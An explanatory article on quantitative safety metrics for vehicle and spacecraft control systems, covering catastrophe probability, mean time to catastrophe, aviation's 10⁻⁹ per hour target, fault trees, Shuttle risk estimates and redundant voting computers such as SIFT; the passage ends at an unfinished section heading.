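# Quantitative safety metrics for neural controllers in vehicles and spacecraft

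## Catastrophe probability and mean time to catastrophe

Engineers of aircraft, cars and spacecraft mainly use two quantitative safety metrics for control systems. The *catastrophe probability* is the chance of at least one catastrophe in a stated exposure, such as an hour, a flight or a mission. The *mean time to catastrophe* is the expected operating time until the first one. Engineers developed both for hardware, where they can measure the failure rate of each part. Software and neural networks fail in other ways, which causes most of the difficulty in applying the metrics today.

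Standards differ slightly in what they count as a catastrophe. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, applies the word to failure conditions that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. By default, it also includes any that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. In spaceflight, NASA's *Failure Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems Recommended Best Practices* (2024) warns that the failure of a critical system can readily cause the loss of the crew or the mission, though a crew can survive the loss of a mission.

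### A controller and its loop

An aeroplane's elevator is the hinged surface on its tail that pitches the nose up or down. A flight computer reads the sensors, compares the measured pitch with the pitch the pilot has asked for, and sends a command to an actuator, which moves the surface. The aeroplane responds, the sensors measure the response, and the cycle repeats. The controller is the computer with its control law, and the control loop is the controller, vehicle, sensors and surroundings acting on one another.

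Whether a fault leads to a crash depends on the whole control loop. González, Chávez-Fuentes and Gray (2008), in *Towards a Metric for the Assessment of Safety Critical Control Systems*, simulated such a loop with a simplified model of the AFTI-F16, an experimental fighter. The model tracked change in speed, angle of attack, pitch rate and pitch angle. The computer issued a new command every 0.004 seconds, except when it stopped for a while at random moments. When no command arrived, one type of actuator went to zero and another repeated the last command. With a single computer in the loop, the repeating actuator kept the aircraft stable over a wider range of failure patterns, even though the computer was the same.

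González and colleagues conclude that an unstable loop has already failed, even if every component works and the aircraft has not yet left its safe range of motion. They propose multiplying the ordinary reliability figure by 1 as long as the working parts can still stabilise the aircraft, and by 0 once they cannot. The correction is coarse, and their model is linear and assumes perfect detection of computer faults. But without the correction, an aircraft that is about to go out of control could get a perfect reliability score, because the calculation would cover only its parts.

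### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a system has not failed by a given time. Safety is the probability that by then the system is either still working or has *failed safe*, meaning that it has stopped working without endangering anyone. A system *fails unsafe* when its failure endangers people or the vehicle. An aircraft's elevator computer fails safe if it detects its own fault and switches itself off while another computer carries on. It fails unsafe if it drives the elevator fully nose-down while its self-test reports no problem. The FAA accordingly counts both loss of function and malfunction as failures.

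Whether a controller can safely stop producing output depends on the vehicle. If a train controller fails this way, the brakes can usually stop the train. An aircraft that needs constant correction has no equivalent safe state, so the same failure may be fatal.

A more reliable computer can be less safe. Suppose computer A fails once every 1,000 hours, and one in 10,000 of its failures is unsafe. Computer B fails once every 10,000 hours, and one in 100 of its failures is unsafe. B is ten times as reliable, but its rate of unsafe failures is 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times A's rate of 10⁻⁷.

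A mean time to failure needs a statement of which failures it counts. In military testing, according to the National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015), the count generally covers operationally critical failures, including system aborts. An aborted sortie therefore counts in full, even when turning back was the safest thing to do. *Challenging the mean time to failure* (2009) argues more broadly that the mean ignores how much is at stake in each failure and for whom, and proposes an average cost of failure instead. Counting catastrophes separately partly addresses that objection, but it still gives an accident with two deaths the same weight as one with two hundred.

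Design mistakes also need separate treatment. The FAA calls a mistake in requirements, design or implementation an *error*, which may cause a failure but is not itself a failure. The distinction matters for software because software doesn't wear out. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* covers 55 incidents of software error in aerospace between 1962 and 2023.

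### The formulas

Let q be the operating time at which the first catastrophe happens. It is a random quantity, and its *survival function* is the probability that no catastrophe has happened by time t:

R(t) = Pr(q > t)

R(t) starts at 1 and falls as t grows. The catastrophe probability for an exposure of length T is whatever has gone from it by then:

P(T) = 1 − R(T)

The *failure rate*, written λ (lambda), is the number of failures per unit of operating time among systems that have not yet failed. Applied to catastrophes, it is the slope of the survival function divided by its height:

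λ(t) = −R′(t) / R(t)

For a short interval Δt, λ(t)Δt is the chance of a catastrophe in that interval, given that none has happened before it. Solving the equation for R gives R(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds).

The mean time to catastrophe is the area under the survival curve:

M = ∫₀^∞ R(t) dt

This follows from dividing time into short intervals of length dt. An interval adds dt to a system's catastrophe-free time only if the system reaches it without a catastrophe, which has probability R(t). Each interval therefore adds R(t) dt on average, and the sum over all intervals is the mean catastrophe-free time.

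The formulas become simple when λ is constant. Then R(t) = exp(−λt), and

P(T) = 1 − exp(−λT),  M = ∫₀^∞ exp(−λt) dt = 1/λ

When λT is small, P(T) is very nearly λT. Because the rate is constant, a system that has run for 5,000 hours is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. The chance of reaching the mean time to catastrophe, 1/λ, without a catastrophe is exp(−1), or about 37%, so a catastrophe is more likely than not before then.

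The mean time to catastrophe depends on what is assumed to happen after a safe failure. DeLong, Smith and Johnson (2005), in *Dependability metrics to assess safety-critical systems*, saw no consensus on a safety counterpart to the mean time to failure and proposed a "mean time to unsafe failure". In their three-state model, the transition rates depend on the failure rate λ and the *coverage* C, the probability that the system detects and handles a fault that has occurred. If both are constant, a working system fails safe at the rate λC and unsafe at the rate λ(1 − C).

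The same hardware can have three different mean times to unsafe failure, depending on whether it is repaired and which systems are included in the average. For example, a system might fail at a rate of λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour, with a fraction C = 0.99 of its failures being safe. If repair after every safe failure returns it to service as good as new, unsafe failures occur at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the mean operating time to the first is a million hours. Without repair, 99% of systems end in the safe state and never fail unsafely, so the mean over all systems is infinite. The mean over only the 1% that fail unsafely is 1/λ, or 10,000 hours.

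A published mean time to catastrophe is hard to use without knowing its convention, and the literature has several. *Analysis of conditional MTTF of fault-tolerant systems* (Choi, Wang and Trivedi, 1998) formalised the mean time to reach a chosen subset of the failure states (MTTF is the mean time to failure). *Defining mean time-to-failure in a particular failure-state for multi-failure-state systems* (Bukowski and Goble, 2001) defined one mean for dangerous failures and another for safe ones. González and colleagues use the term "mean time to fail unsafe". *Mean Time to Unsafe Failure* (White, 2002) described the methods for computing mean time to unsafe failure as still at an early stage. The convention that assumes repair suits airliners, since airlines repair them. Equating unsafe failure with catastrophe is somewhat conservative, because a pilot sometimes recovers from an unsafe failure.

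### One in a billion per hour

At a constant catastrophe rate of λ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, roughly the ceiling that aviation regulators set for each catastrophic failure condition, the probability of catastrophe on a ten-hour flight is 1 − exp(−10⁻⁸) ≈ 10⁻⁸. The mean time to catastrophe is 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years of uninterrupted flight.

A mean time to catastrophe of 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years, is the reciprocal of a constant hourly rate and does not imply that an aeroplane could last that long. Similarly, if one in a thousand thirty-year-olds dies each year, the reciprocal of that rate is a thousand years, but nobody lives that long because the death rate rises with age. The failure rate of machines also changes with age. It starts high because of manufacturing defects, then settles, and finally rises again as parts wear out. The FAA tells applicants to use the rates from the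 middle period, after "infant mortality" and before wear-out, and to deal with wear by replacing parts in time. The constant rate therefore applies to aircraft only during their maintained service life.

What the rate does describe is a fleet. The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times a failure condition should occur over the entire operating life of all aeroplanes of a type, divided by the total hours that they will fly. Multiplying back gives the expected number of catastrophes:

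expected number = λ × total fleet hours

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 9 × 10⁷ flight hours. At a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.09, and the probability of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.09), or about 8.6%. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, the expected number is nine. These figures cover a single failure condition. An aircraft has many, and if each can cause a catastrophe by itself, their rates add.

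### Per hour, per mile, per flight or per mission

A catastrophe probability means little without its unit of exposure, such as an hour or a flight. For ten-hour flights, 10⁻⁹ per hour and 10⁻⁹ per flight differ by a factor of ten. The US Air Force's Center of Excellence for Airworthiness defines the probability of a mishap either per flying hour or per sortie. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that accident statistics are given per million flights, departures or flight hours, and prefers time because it relates best to people's lives.

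An hourly average can be misleading when the risk is concentrated in one phase of flight. Suppose a fault in an automatic landing system causes a catastrophe in one landing out of 10⁸. The average is 10⁻⁹ per hour over a ten-hour flight, which seems to meet the target, but 10⁻⁸ per hour over a one-hour flight, which misses it, even though the landing is equally dangerous in both cases. The FAA avoids this problem by applying the requirement per flight for failure conditions that matter only in certain phases. The applicant converts to an hourly figure by dividing by one hour, whatever the length of the flight, so the landing system's figure is always 10⁻⁸.

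Catastrophe rates for cars are usually given per mile, so converting them to hourly rates requires the car's speed. A rate of 10⁻⁸ per mile is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 20 miles per hour and 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 60. For spacecraft the unit is often the mission, which may combine a few violent minutes of launch and re-entry with months of coasting. Dividing a mission's catastrophe probability by its hours gives an average that doesn't match the hourly risk in any of those phases.

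Even in steady flight, the probability of catastrophe can grow faster than in proportion to time. MathPages' *Regulating Risk* shows that if a redundant system fails completely only when n independent parts all fail on the same mission, the probability typically grows with the nth power of the mission's length. Making a mission four times as long then makes complete failure 16 times as likely when n = 2 and 64 times as likely when n = 3.

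The probability of catastrophe on a flight of average length differs from the average probability over all flights. If half of all flights last one hour and half last nine, the mean length is five hours. For n = 2, risk is proportional to the square of the flight's length, so a calculation based on the five-hour flight uses 25 where the true average is 41, and understates the risk by a factor of 1.64. For a more realistic spread of durations, MathPages puts the factor at only 1.09 for n = 2 and 1.56 for n = 4, both small compared with the other uncertainties. The factor reaches 5.02 for n = 4 when most flights are either very short or very long. The FAA asks for a better model wherever using the typical flight would be misleading, such as when a fluid leak becomes critical only on a longer flight.

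### What the mean leaves out

Two systems can have the same mean time to catastrophe but very different risks on the next trip. DeLong and colleagues describe lifetimes with the Weibull distribution, R(t) = exp(−(t/η)ᵏ), because it covers failure rates that fall (k below 1), stay constant (k = 1) or rise (k above 1). The scale η stretches the curve in time. The table compares three controllers, each with η set to give a mean of 10,000 hours.

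| Failure rate over time | k | η (hours) | Mean (hours) | Catastrophe probability in the first 10 hours | Average time of catastrophe, if it comes within those 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.5 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 4.4% | 3.3 hours |
| Constant | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 5.0 hours |
| Rising | 2 | 11,284 | 10,000 | 0.00008% | 6.7 hours |

On a ten-hour first flight, the controller with the falling rate is more than 50,000 times as likely to cause a catastrophe as the one with the rising rate. Their mean times to catastrophe are equal because a few units of the falling-rate controller survive their early hours and then last a very long time, which raises the average without making the first flight any safer.

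The last column gives the same kind of quantity that *Expected Time to Failure of a Parallel System* (Reistle and Brehm, 2026, NASA Johnson Space Center) calculates for redundant systems without repair. This is the expected time of failure, given that the system fails before the mission ends. It can matter more to a crew than the overall mean, because their options for getting home depend on how far the mission has progressed.

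All of these calculations require a known survival function or failure rate. A *learned controller* is a controller, or a part of one such as its perception, whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data or rewards, usually by training a neural network. Its failure rate is hard to obtain because it can give a wrong command even when no part has failed, in situations whose frequency is not well known, and because direct measurement takes too long. Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that classical statistical methods require impractically large amounts of testing even for conventional software.

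## Targets and fault trees, 1950s to 1980s

The target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophes per flight hour comes from the 1960s, when British regulators were preparing to certify Concorde. Before that, authorities judged aeroplane systems mainly by engineering rules, such as the single-fault criterion, under which no single failure may endanger the aircraft. As aircraft systems took over more critical functions and interacted more, regulators also needed a numerical target to decide which combinations of failures were improbable enough to accept.

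### The reasoning behind 10⁻⁹

The British regulators started from accident records. By the FAA's account, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They reasoned that systems on a new aeroplane should do no worse:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ severe accidents per hour from all systems together

Nobody could check a design against this total without first analysing every system on the aeroplane. The regulators therefore assumed that an aeroplane has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, such as the loss of all elevator control, and gave each an equal share:

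10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition

The Joint Aviation Authorities, then Europe's association of aviation regulators, repeated this derivation in their own guidance and called the figure of 100 arbitrary. If an aeroplane had 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems would cause three times as many accidents as intended.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values. Its current guidance, AC 25.1309-1B of August 2024, uses the same categories as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's AMC 25.1309. The permitted rate is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a "major" failure condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" one, which may kill or seriously injure a few people, and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. For catastrophic conditions, the FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times as high.

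With narrow exceptions, the FAA doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. It also rejects a calculation that meets the 10⁻⁹ target if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. The FAA intends its probability targets only for "statistically controllable" hazards and says they are not goals for the accident rate.

### Targets for factories, cars and spacecraft

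Other industries later set numerical targets that look similar but measure different things. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, assigns each safety function, such as closing a valve before a vessel bursts, one of four safety integrity levels. At the highest level, a function that works continuously may fail dangerously between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ times per hour. For a rarely used function, the same level instead limits the probability of failure on demand to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

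The corresponding standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, has a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for the most critical functions, such as preventing unintended steering. The target covers only random hardware failures. If a camera system works as built but mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, that error doesn't count towards the 10⁻⁸.

Such a mistake does count under European Union rules for approving fully automated vehicles. In a footnote to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the European Commission suggests an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. This aggregate limit covers deaths from both driving mistakes and broken parts, and a crash that kills four people counts four times. A thousand vehicles that each run 3,000 hours a year would reach the limit with 0.3 deaths a year.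 Manufacturers may use another metric if they show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. The Commission left the footnote unchanged when it added rules for automated valet parking in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

NASA accepts far higher risks in crewed spaceflight. Its threshold for losing the crew on a 210-day commercial flight to the International Space Station is 1 in 200, according to Space.com's *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (2026). For the first two Artemis Moon landings, the threshold is 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission, which leaves about 1 in 117 for launch, the journeys out and back, and re-entry. Both Artemis figures come from a report by NASA's inspector general, covered in Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of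 moon lander risk* (2026). The inspector general's office wrote the report before NASA added a test flight in Earth orbit to the programme in February 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026).

| Field | Target | Unit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large civil aeroplanes (FAA, EASA) | 10⁻⁹ | Average probability per flight hour | Each catastrophic failure condition |
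| Industrial systems (IEC 61508, highest level) | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Dangerous failures per hour | One safety function in continuous use |
| Road-vehicle hardware (ISO 26262, highest level) | Below 10⁻⁸ | Failures per hour of operation | Random hardware failures that violate one safety goal |
| Automated driving (EU) | 10⁻⁷, indicative | Fatalities per hour of operation | All deaths, from faults and driving mistakes |
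| Commercial crew (NASA) | 1 in 200 | Per 210-day mission | Loss of the crew |
| First two Artemis landings (NASA) | 1 in 30 | Per mission | Loss of the crew, including 1 in 40 for lunar operations |

A threshold is a limit on acceptable risk rather than a prediction, although Space.com describes the Artemis figures as estimates. NASA has been reluctant to publish predictions. Shortly before Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, officials declined to give a probability of failure. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, cited the small amount of data.

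### How a fault tree works

To show that a design meets a target as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers need to calculate the probability of an event they will probably never observe. The usual method is *fault tree analysis*. H. A. Watson of Bell Telephone Laboratories devised it in the early 1960s for the US Air Force, which wanted to know how faults in the launch control system of its Minuteman nuclear missiles could cause an unauthorised launch. Boeing then applied it to the rest of the missile system.

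The analysis begins with the *top event*, the outcome to avoid, and works backwards through its causes. At each step, the analyst joins the causes with an OR gate if any one of them would be enough to produce the event, or with an AND gate if all of them have to happen together. The process stops at *basic events*, such as the failure of a single part, whose probabilities come from test or service data.

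For independent events A and B, with probabilities a and b, the gates follow the ordinary rules of probability:

AND: Pr(A and B) = ab
OR: Pr(A or B) = a + b − ab ≈ a + b, when both are small

Consider an aeroplane on a one-hour flight, where the top event is the loss of elevator control. Two computers can each control the elevator, and each fails with probability 10⁻⁴ during the flight. A single electrical supply feeds both and fails with probability 10⁻⁷. Two hydraulic systems can each move the elevator, and each fails with probability 10⁻⁵. Write C₁ and C₂ for the failures of the computers, S for the failure of the supply, and H₁ and H₂ for the failures of the hydraulic systems. The tree is then:

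Top event = [(C₁ OR S) AND (C₂ OR S)] OR (H₁ AND H₂)

The two computer channels aren't independent, because both stop if the supply S fails. Calculating upwards one gate at a time misses this dependence. That method gives each channel a loss probability of 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁷, then squares it to get about 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ for the loss of both.

Engineers avoid this mistake by first finding the *minimal cut sets*. A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if removing any one of them would prevent it. Here the minimal cut sets are S alone, C₁ with C₂, and H₁ with H₂. The combination of C₁ and S is a cut set too, but it isn't minimal because S is enough without C₁. When all the probabilities are small, the probability of the top event is close to the sum over the minimal cut sets:

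| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| S | 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| C₁, C₂ | 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ | 100 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| H₁, H₂ | 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Total | | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The correct total is about eleven times what the gate-by-gate calculation gives, and the electrical supply accounts for 91% of it. The cut sets also show what to change. Giving each computer its own supply removes the single point of failure and lowers the total to 1.0 × 10⁻⁸, still ten times the target. Adding a third computer with its own supply lowers the total to 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the hydraulic systems then account for most of it because losing all three computers is so improbable. This last figure holds only if no common cause, such as a design mistake shared by all three computers, disables them together.

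In the FAA's own worked example, a design meets the overall target but fails two other tests. It has seven minimal cut sets for a 2.5-hour flight, and their probabilities add up to 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, just inside the target. Several cut sets contain a *latent failure*, which stays hidden until an inspection or a further failure reveals it. An aeroplane with a latent failure may be one further failure away from a catastrophe without anyone knowing, so for catastrophes that take only two failures, the FAA limits the probability of the latent one to 1 in 1,000. One such part in the example fails 4 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so the calculated probability that it has already failed is 4 × 10⁻³, four times the limit. The design fails the second test because, once a different part has failed unnoticed, the remaining failure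 has a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, above the limit of about 10⁻⁵.

### Adding sequences and uncertainty

A fault tree gives the probability of one top event. It isn't well suited to accidents whose outcome depends on later events and on which safeguards work. *Probabilistic risk assessment* adds these sequences of events, usually with an *event tree*, which starts from an initiating event and branches each time a safeguard may succeed or fail. Fault trees can supply the probabilities at the branches. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen, combined the two methods to assess nuclear power stations.

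Suppose a thruster valve on a crewed spacecraft leaks on one mission in 500. The crew detects the leak with probability 0.9 and can then close an isolation valve, which works with probability 0.98. If either step fails, the spacecraft is lost.

| Sequence after the leak | Calculation | Frequency per mission | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew detects it, valve closes | 0.002 × 0.9 × 0.98 | 0.001764 | Shortened mission |
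| Crew detects it, valve sticks | 0.002 × 0.9 × 0.02 | 0.000036 | Loss of the crew |
| Crew misses it | 0.002 × 0.1 | 0.0002 | Loss of the crew |

Adding the last two rows gives 0.000236, or about 1 in 4,200 missions. Better detection would help much more than a better valve.

The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, written for NASA during the Shuttle programme, defines risk as a complete list of such sequences. Each entry has a scenario, its likelihood and the damage that it does. The damage can run from 0 for none to 100 for the loss of the vehicle. Adding up the frequencies of all scenarios with damage x or more gives a *risk curve*:

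Φ(x) = sum of φⱼ over all scenarios j whose damage is at least x

Here φⱼ is how often scenario j would occur per mission if the same mission could be flown very many times. Φ(100) is therefore the frequency of losing the vehicle. Analysts can also sort the list by subsystem or by phase of flight to see where the risk comes from.

Nobody knows these frequencies exactly. If the probability of detecting the leak is somewhere between 0.8 and 0.99, the risk to the crew is somewhere between 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 17,000. The National Academies therefore recommend replacing each single number with a probability distribution over its possible values, and updating the distribution by Bayes' theorem as tests and flights provide evidence. This produces a family of risk curves at different levels of confidence. An analyst might be 99% confident that the frequency of losing the vehicle is no more than 1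 in 100.

### The Space Shuttle estimates

The Space Shuttle flew and failed often enough to allow a rare comparison of such estimates with its actual record. In January 1986, *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds into the programme's 25th flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986) that estimates of the probability of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

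The 24 successful flights before *Challenger* couldn't have justified the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, because even at a true risk of 1 in 10 there was an 8% chance of seeing no loss in 24 flights. The accident was strong evidence against their figure, since one loss in 25 flights is about 790 times as likely at a risk of 1 in 100 as at 1 in 100,000. By Bayes' theorem, someone who had been 99% sure that the risk was 1 in 100,000, and had given the other 1% to a risk of 1 in 100, should have been only 11% sure of the managers' figure after the accident.

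NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. At a constant risk of 1 in 100,000, the probability of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' 1 in 100, it would have been 39%, so their figure fits the record well. The observed rate is 1 in 68, but two accidents give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19, even assuming every flight was equally risky.

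Later analysis suggests that they weren't. According to the inspector general's report that Space.com quotes, managers thought they were operating at a threshold of 1 in 100, but years later NASA put the risk on the early flights at 1 in 10. This account differs from Feynman's, perhaps because it refers to other managers or another time. The record of the first 25 flights doesn't distinguish clearly between the two figures. At 1 in 10, the chance of no more than one loss was 27%, and at 1 in 100 the chance of at least one was 22%. The case for 1 in 10 therefore rests on reanalysing what could have gone wrong.

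Both accidents began with problems that NASA had seen on earlier flights. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in *Challenger*'s solid rocket boosters, and hot gas had damaged such rings before. Each joint had a second O-ring as a backup, but the cold on the morning of the launch made both too stiff to seal properly. Multiplying the two rings' failure probabilities, as if the failures were independent, would have greatly understated the danger. *Columbia* was lost because foam from its external tank broke a hole in the wing during launch, which let in hot gas on re-entry. Foam had also come off on earlier flights, and managers had begun to treat it mainly as a maintenance problem.

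A fault tree in effect assigns zero probability to any cause it omits. Suppose an analysis puts the risk of losing a spacecraft at 1 in 1,000, and every number in it is right, but causes outside the tree add 1 in 100. The true risk is then about 1 in 91. Making the analysed parts ten times safer would reduce the calculated risk to 1 in 10,000, but the true risk only to about 1 in 99. The calculation is still useful for comparing designs and finding the weakest known part, but its total is at best a lower bound on the risk, unless pessimistic numbers elsewhere offset the missing causes.

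Test flights can reveal some of the missing causes. The uncrewed Artemis I capsule returned to Earth in 2022 with chunks of its heat shield broken off, and engineers needed more than a year to find an explanation they trusted (Stahl, 2026, *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*). But flights can reveal only causes that occur reasonably often, and rarer causes matter more as the target gets lower. If the calculated rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, one omitted cause that occurs once in ten million hours makes the true rate about a hundred times as high. The Joint Aviation Authorities knowingly left software errors out of the probability calculation because they considered it infeasible to assess how many errors remained after testing, or of what kind. They relied instead on separate standards for developing the software.

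## Redundant control computers, 1970s onwards

Airliners of the 1970s carried computers for navigation and flight control, but if one failed, the crew could take over its job or do without it. NASA was studying aircraft that would save fuel by giving up much of their natural stability, so a computer would have to correct their motion constantly. In 1973 it asked SRI, a research institute in California, to build an experimental computer dependable enough for this, according to SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance*. The target was a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour on a ten-hour flight. In *SIFT*, Wensley, Lamport and colleagues (1978) put the failure rate of a single processor at about 10⁻⁴ per hour, about 100,000 times the target.

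Nobody could manufacture a single processor that was reliable enough, so the designers combined several ordinary ones and calculated the failure probability of the combination from the failure rates of its parts.

### Three computers and a vote

In *triple modular redundancy*, three computers perform the same calculation on the same inputs, and a voter passes on the result that at least two of them agree on, so one faulty computer has no effect. Analysts usually count the system as failed once two computers have failed. This is slightly pessimistic, because the voter can sometimes still pass on the correct result when two computers are faulty.

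A *Markov chain* describes such a system as a set of states, with a rate for each move from one state to another. What happens next depends only on the current state, and not on how the system reached it. Butler and Johnson (1995), in *Techniques for Modeling the Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, a NASA tutorial, need only three states for the voting system:

three working → two working → failed

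If each computer fails at rate λ, the first move has rate 3λ because any of the three may fail, and the second has rate 2λ because two are left. The failed state is *absorbing*, meaning the system never leaves it.

Let p₃(t), p₂(t) and p_F(t) be the probabilities of being in the three states at time t. Each changes by what flows in minus what flows out:

p₃′ = −3λp₃
p₂′ = 3λp₃ − 2λp₂
p_F′ = 2λp₂

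All three computers work at the start, so p₃(0) = 1 and the first equation gives p₃ = exp(−3λt). Putting this into the second equation and multiplying through by exp(2λt) gives

d/dt [p₂ exp(2λt)] = 3λ exp(−λt)

Integrating from 0 to t gives p₂ = 3exp(−2λt) − 3exp(−3λt). The system survives as long as it is in either of the first two states, so its survival function is

R(t) = p₃ + p₂ = 3exp(−2λt) − 2exp(−3λt)

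At λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour, a single computer fails during a ten-hour flight with probability 10⁻³. The voting system fails with probability 1 − R(10), which is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, more than 300 times lower. On short flights, 1 − R(t) is approximately 3(λt)², because there are three pairs of computers, and both members of a given pair fail with probability (λt)².

### Why the mean time gets worse

The mean time to failure is the area under R(t), which for the voting system is

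M = 3/(2λ) − 2/(3λ) = 5/(6λ) ≈ 8,333 hours

A single computer has a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours. Adding two computers and a voter makes the system 300 times better by one metric and 17% worse by the other.

The mean is lower because the first failure among three computers comes after 3,333 hours on average, a third of the time for a single computer. The remaining two must then both keep working, which they do for another 5,000 hours on average. The table shows that the single computer's advantage appears only late.

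| Operating time without repair (hours) | Failure probability, one computer | Failure probability, three with voting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.0003% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| 6,931 | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 69% |
| 20,000 | 86% | 95% |

The curves cross at t = ln 2 / λ, or 6,931 hours. That is longer than any airliner flight, but the mean time before failure depends on the whole curve. Wensley and colleagues therefore designed for a high probability of surviving a short period, such as a ten-hour flight, rather than for a long mean time before failure.

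The disagreement disappears if mechanics replace failed computers between flights. Each flight then starts with three working computers, and the system fails during a flight with probability 3 × 10⁻⁶, so its mean time to failure is about 330,000 flights, or 3.3 million hours. For a single computer it is still 10,000 hours. The 8,333-hour figure applies only to a system that is never repaired.

Spacecraft are often in that position. At the same failure rate, a single computer has a 40% chance of failing on a 210-day mission, and three with voting have a 35% chance, so the redundancy helps only a little. On a mission of more than 289 days, three computers with voting would be more likely to fail than one. Long missions therefore need spares or repairs as well as voting.

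### Replacing a failed computer in flight

A failure probability of 3 × 10⁻⁶ over ten hours averages 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, still 300 times the target. SRI's computer, SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance), came closer to the target by removing faulty processors during the flight. Its software did the voting and the repairs, and its processors were off-the-shelf minicomputers.

SIFT ran each critical task on several processors, usually three. A processor that needed the result read every copy, each over a different data bus, and took the majority value. Processors could read each other's memories but write only to their own, so a faulty one couldn't corrupt another's data. Each processor recorded disagreements. When at least two processors reported the same unit as faulty, a supervising program, itself run in triplicate, moved that unit's tasks elsewhere. The system could then tolerate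 another failure, as long as enough working processors remained.

At the same time, NASA funded a second computer, the Fault-Tolerant Multiprocessor (FTMP), from the Draper Laboratory. It synchronized its processors much more tightly than SIFT did and voted in hardware. SIFT later ran for years at NASA's Langley Research Center.

Ordinary fault trees can't describe this kind of repair, because the result depends on the order and timing of events. For example, a system may survive two failures an hour apart but go down if they happen a second apart. The SIFT designers therefore used a Markov-like model with three counts in each state: how many processors had failed, how many of those failures the system had detected, and how many it had dealt with. They assumed that any further failure during a reconfiguration would bring the system down.

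NASA's Langley centre later wrote programs to solve such models. One of them, SURE, calculates upper and lower bounds on the failure probability. Measured recoveries don't occur at a constant rate, so the user enters the mean and standard deviation of the recovery time instead.

Butler and Johnson demonstrate SURE on three voting computers with one spare, which can't fail while it is switched off. Replacing a failed computer takes 0.0027 hours, or about ten seconds, on average. At λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour, SURE puts the failure probability over ten hours between 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ and 4.6 × 10⁻⁹. The upper figure is the sum of two terms:

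| How the system fails | Calculation | Probability in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Second failure during the replacement | 3λ × 2λ × 0.0027 × 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Two more failures after the replacement | 3λ × 3λ × 2λ × 10³ / 6 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

One spare reduces the failure probability about 650-fold but raises the mean time to failure without repair only from 8,333 to about 11,700 hours. The ten seconds of replacement matter more when the computers are more reliable. At a failure rate of λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, failures during that interval make up 98% of the total.

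Whether this design is good enough depends on the unit of exposure. It averages about 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour, which meets a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Butler and Johnson give the usual requirement for flight-critical electronics as 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight, and the design's failure probability over ten hours is more than four times that.

The bounds also hold only for the model, and the model may be wrong. Engineers can take the failure rates of parts from service records and measure recovery times by injecting faults. But Butler and Johnson point out that checking the whole model by experiment would take at least as much testing as measuring the system's lifetime directly. They call reliability modelling more an art than an exact science, and recommend that a team of experts scrutinise the model.

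### A fault that looks different to each observer

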